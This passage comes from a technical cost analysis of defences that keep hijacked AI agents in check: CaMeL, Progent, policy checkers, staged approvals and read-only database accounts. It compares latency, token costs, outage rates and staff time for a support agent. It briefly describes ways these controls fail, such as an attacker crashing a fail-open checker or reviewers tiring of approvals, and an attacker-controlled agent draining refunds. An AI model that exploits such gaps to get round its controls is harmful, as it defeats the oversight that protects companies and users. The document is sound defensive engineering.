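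CaMeL adds considerably more delay. *AttriGuard* (2026) found that CaMeL took an average of 165 seconds per task with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 105 seconds with Llama 3.3 70B, on AgentDojo tasks that included an attack. It put CaMeL's delay at roughly 10 to 100 times that of an undefended agent. Almost three minutes is probably too long for an employee who wants a ticket summarised.

When CaMeL operates a computer through the screen, output tokens increase by a much larger factor than input tokens. On 17 tasks in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), input rose from 1.80 to 2.95 million tokens with the defense, while output rose from 13,120 to 456,105, about 35 times as many. The planning model can't see the screen, so it must write a long plan that covers whatever might appear there. The defended agent also had five attempts at each task, which may account for part of the increase. Model charges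 came to $5.40, or about 32 cents per task, and a further check against misleading page content raised the total to $11.57.

OBPE makes no extra model calls because people write its policies in advance. The reviewer that Millstone and colleagues compared it with made 930 extra calls, more than four per run. They did not measure the delay OBPE's proxy adds. If the checker runs on the company's own network, the delay should be small compared with the seconds a model takes to reply.

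### Storage, outages and people's time

Storage matters only for designs that stage changes, which CaMeL and Progent do not. If the support agent staged 100,000 ticket changes a year and the company kept 10 kilobytes for each, it would need one gigabyte. Files can take more space, depending on whether the system saves only what changed, as YoloFS does, or copies an entire project folder. The logs need more thought than the disk space because, as Millstone and colleagues warn, they reveal how employees work. They recommend keeping logs only for a short time, telling staff what the logs contain and never using them in employment decisions.

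A checker that fails closed refuses every request when it can't load a policy or confirm an agent's identity. This is the safe choice, since an attacker could otherwise get past the checker by crashing it, but it turns each fault into an outage. Suppose the checker, the policy store and the identity service each work 99.9 per cent of the time, and their faults are independent. All three work together for

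$$0.999^3 \approx 99.7\%$$

of the time, so the agent can't make changes for about two hours a month. Millstone and colleagues report no outage figures for OBPE. The support team can cope with two hours because employees can still change tickets themselves, and the agent can still read if its read-only interface doesn't depend on the same services. A company whose agent handles urgent work would need a spare checker.

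People's time is harder to estimate. Shi, He and colleagues report that only 6 per cent of Progent's policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval, but they had already allowed the common read-only tools for every task. An employee who tires of approving requests also provides less protection than was budgeted for. Millstone and colleagues suggest reviewing the policy when the number of approvals rises.

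### An illustrative budget for the support agent

The following figures are invented, and a company should replace them with its own. The support agent handles 1,000 tasks a day, 250 days a year, and 400 tickets a day need a new status. An engineer costs €600 a day, and support staff cost €30 an hour. Changing a status by hand takes 30 seconds and costs €0.25. Reviewing a staged change takes 15 seconds.

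| | Database account without write rights | Typed action interface | Staging with approval of every change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building it | 5 days, €3,000 | 30 days, €18,000 | 50 days, €30,000 |
| Upkeep per year | 5 days, €3,000 | 25 days, €15,000 | 40 days, €24,000 |
| Staff time per year | €25,000, making changes by hand | None | €12,500, reviewing changes |
| Average yearly cost over three years | €29,000 | €21,000 | €46,500 |
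| What an attacker controlling the agent could change | Nothing | The status of French tickets | Nothing, unless someone approves it |

The typed interface is cheapest at this volume because it saves employees 833 hours a year. Staging every change for approval costs more than having staff make the changes themselves, because reviewing a change takes half as long as making it and the company still has to maintain the system. Approval is better kept for large or unusual changes.

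None of the three options adds a model call. The company could instead have a model write a policy for every task. If an ordinary task cost €0.02 in tokens and costs rose by the ratio measured for Progent, the company's yearly model bill would increase from €5,000 to about €18,000. The extra €13,000 is close to the yearly upkeep of the typed interface.

### Cheap measures that remove the most risk

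Removing access the agent doesn't need gives the most protection for the effort. A database administrator can create an account without write rights in an hour or two. Leaving out the shell takes no work if the harness lets the company choose the agent's tools. Keeping the write password on another machine and attaching no cloud role also take little work.

The next controls are limits that ordinary code can apply without understanding the task, such as a cap on how many tickets the agent may change per task. The cap might take a day to build. Full staging would handle an oversized batch more gracefully but would cost far more.

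Later refinements often cost more and add less security. In the current version of *Progent*, the first policy alone reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 2.5 per cent, and updating the policy during the task reduced them to 1.0 per cent. Updates provided only 4 per cent of the total reduction but accounted for 82 per cent of the added time in the 2025 measurements. Sometimes their main benefit was helping agents complete tasks. In the 2025 tests, updates raised the share of office-chat tasks completed from 61.9 to 90.5 per cent, because the agents couldn't know at the start which tools they would need. With some weaker models, updates made attacks considerably more successful. A company whose tasks are predictable can reasonably leave updates off.

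### When to withhold write access

Giving the agent write access saves money only if

$$n(h - fr) > U + \frac{K}{T} + D.$$

Here $n$ is the number of changes a year, $h$ the cost of making one by hand, $r$ the cost of reviewing one, and $f$ the share of changes that someone reviews. On the other side, $U$ is the extra yearly upkeep, $K$ the extra cost of building the interface, $T$ the number of years it lasts, and $D$ the average yearly damage the company expects from write access.

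The typed interface would save $100{,}000 \times €0.25 = €25{,}000$ a year in staff time. Building and maintaining it would cost €17,000 a year more than the read-only account, so write access is worthwhile if the expected damage is below €8,000 a year. Wrong statuses on French tickets would probably cost much less than that. But if only 200 tickets a day needed a change, the staff time saved would be worth €12,500, which is less than the extra €17,000, and the company should keep the agent read-only.

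A cheaper compromise is for the agent to suggest a change and the ticket system to show the employee a form with the new status filled in. The employee checks the form and saves it with their own login, so the agent never needs write access. If the form takes five days to build and three days a year to maintain, and each change takes the employee 15 seconds, this option costs about €19,300 a year over three years. That is slightly less than the typed interface, which becomes cheaper only above roughly 450 changes a day. As with any approval, ordinary code should fill in the ticket's current details.

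Withholding access is also the better choice when nobody owns the schema, when a field's meaning changes often, or when one mistake could cost more than years of savings. An attacker could take €50,000 in small refunds through the billing agent, which is more than six years of the support agent's €8,000 annual margin. A limit of €2,000 a day across all refunds would cap the loss at €2,000 before the next morning, provided someone checks the total each evening.
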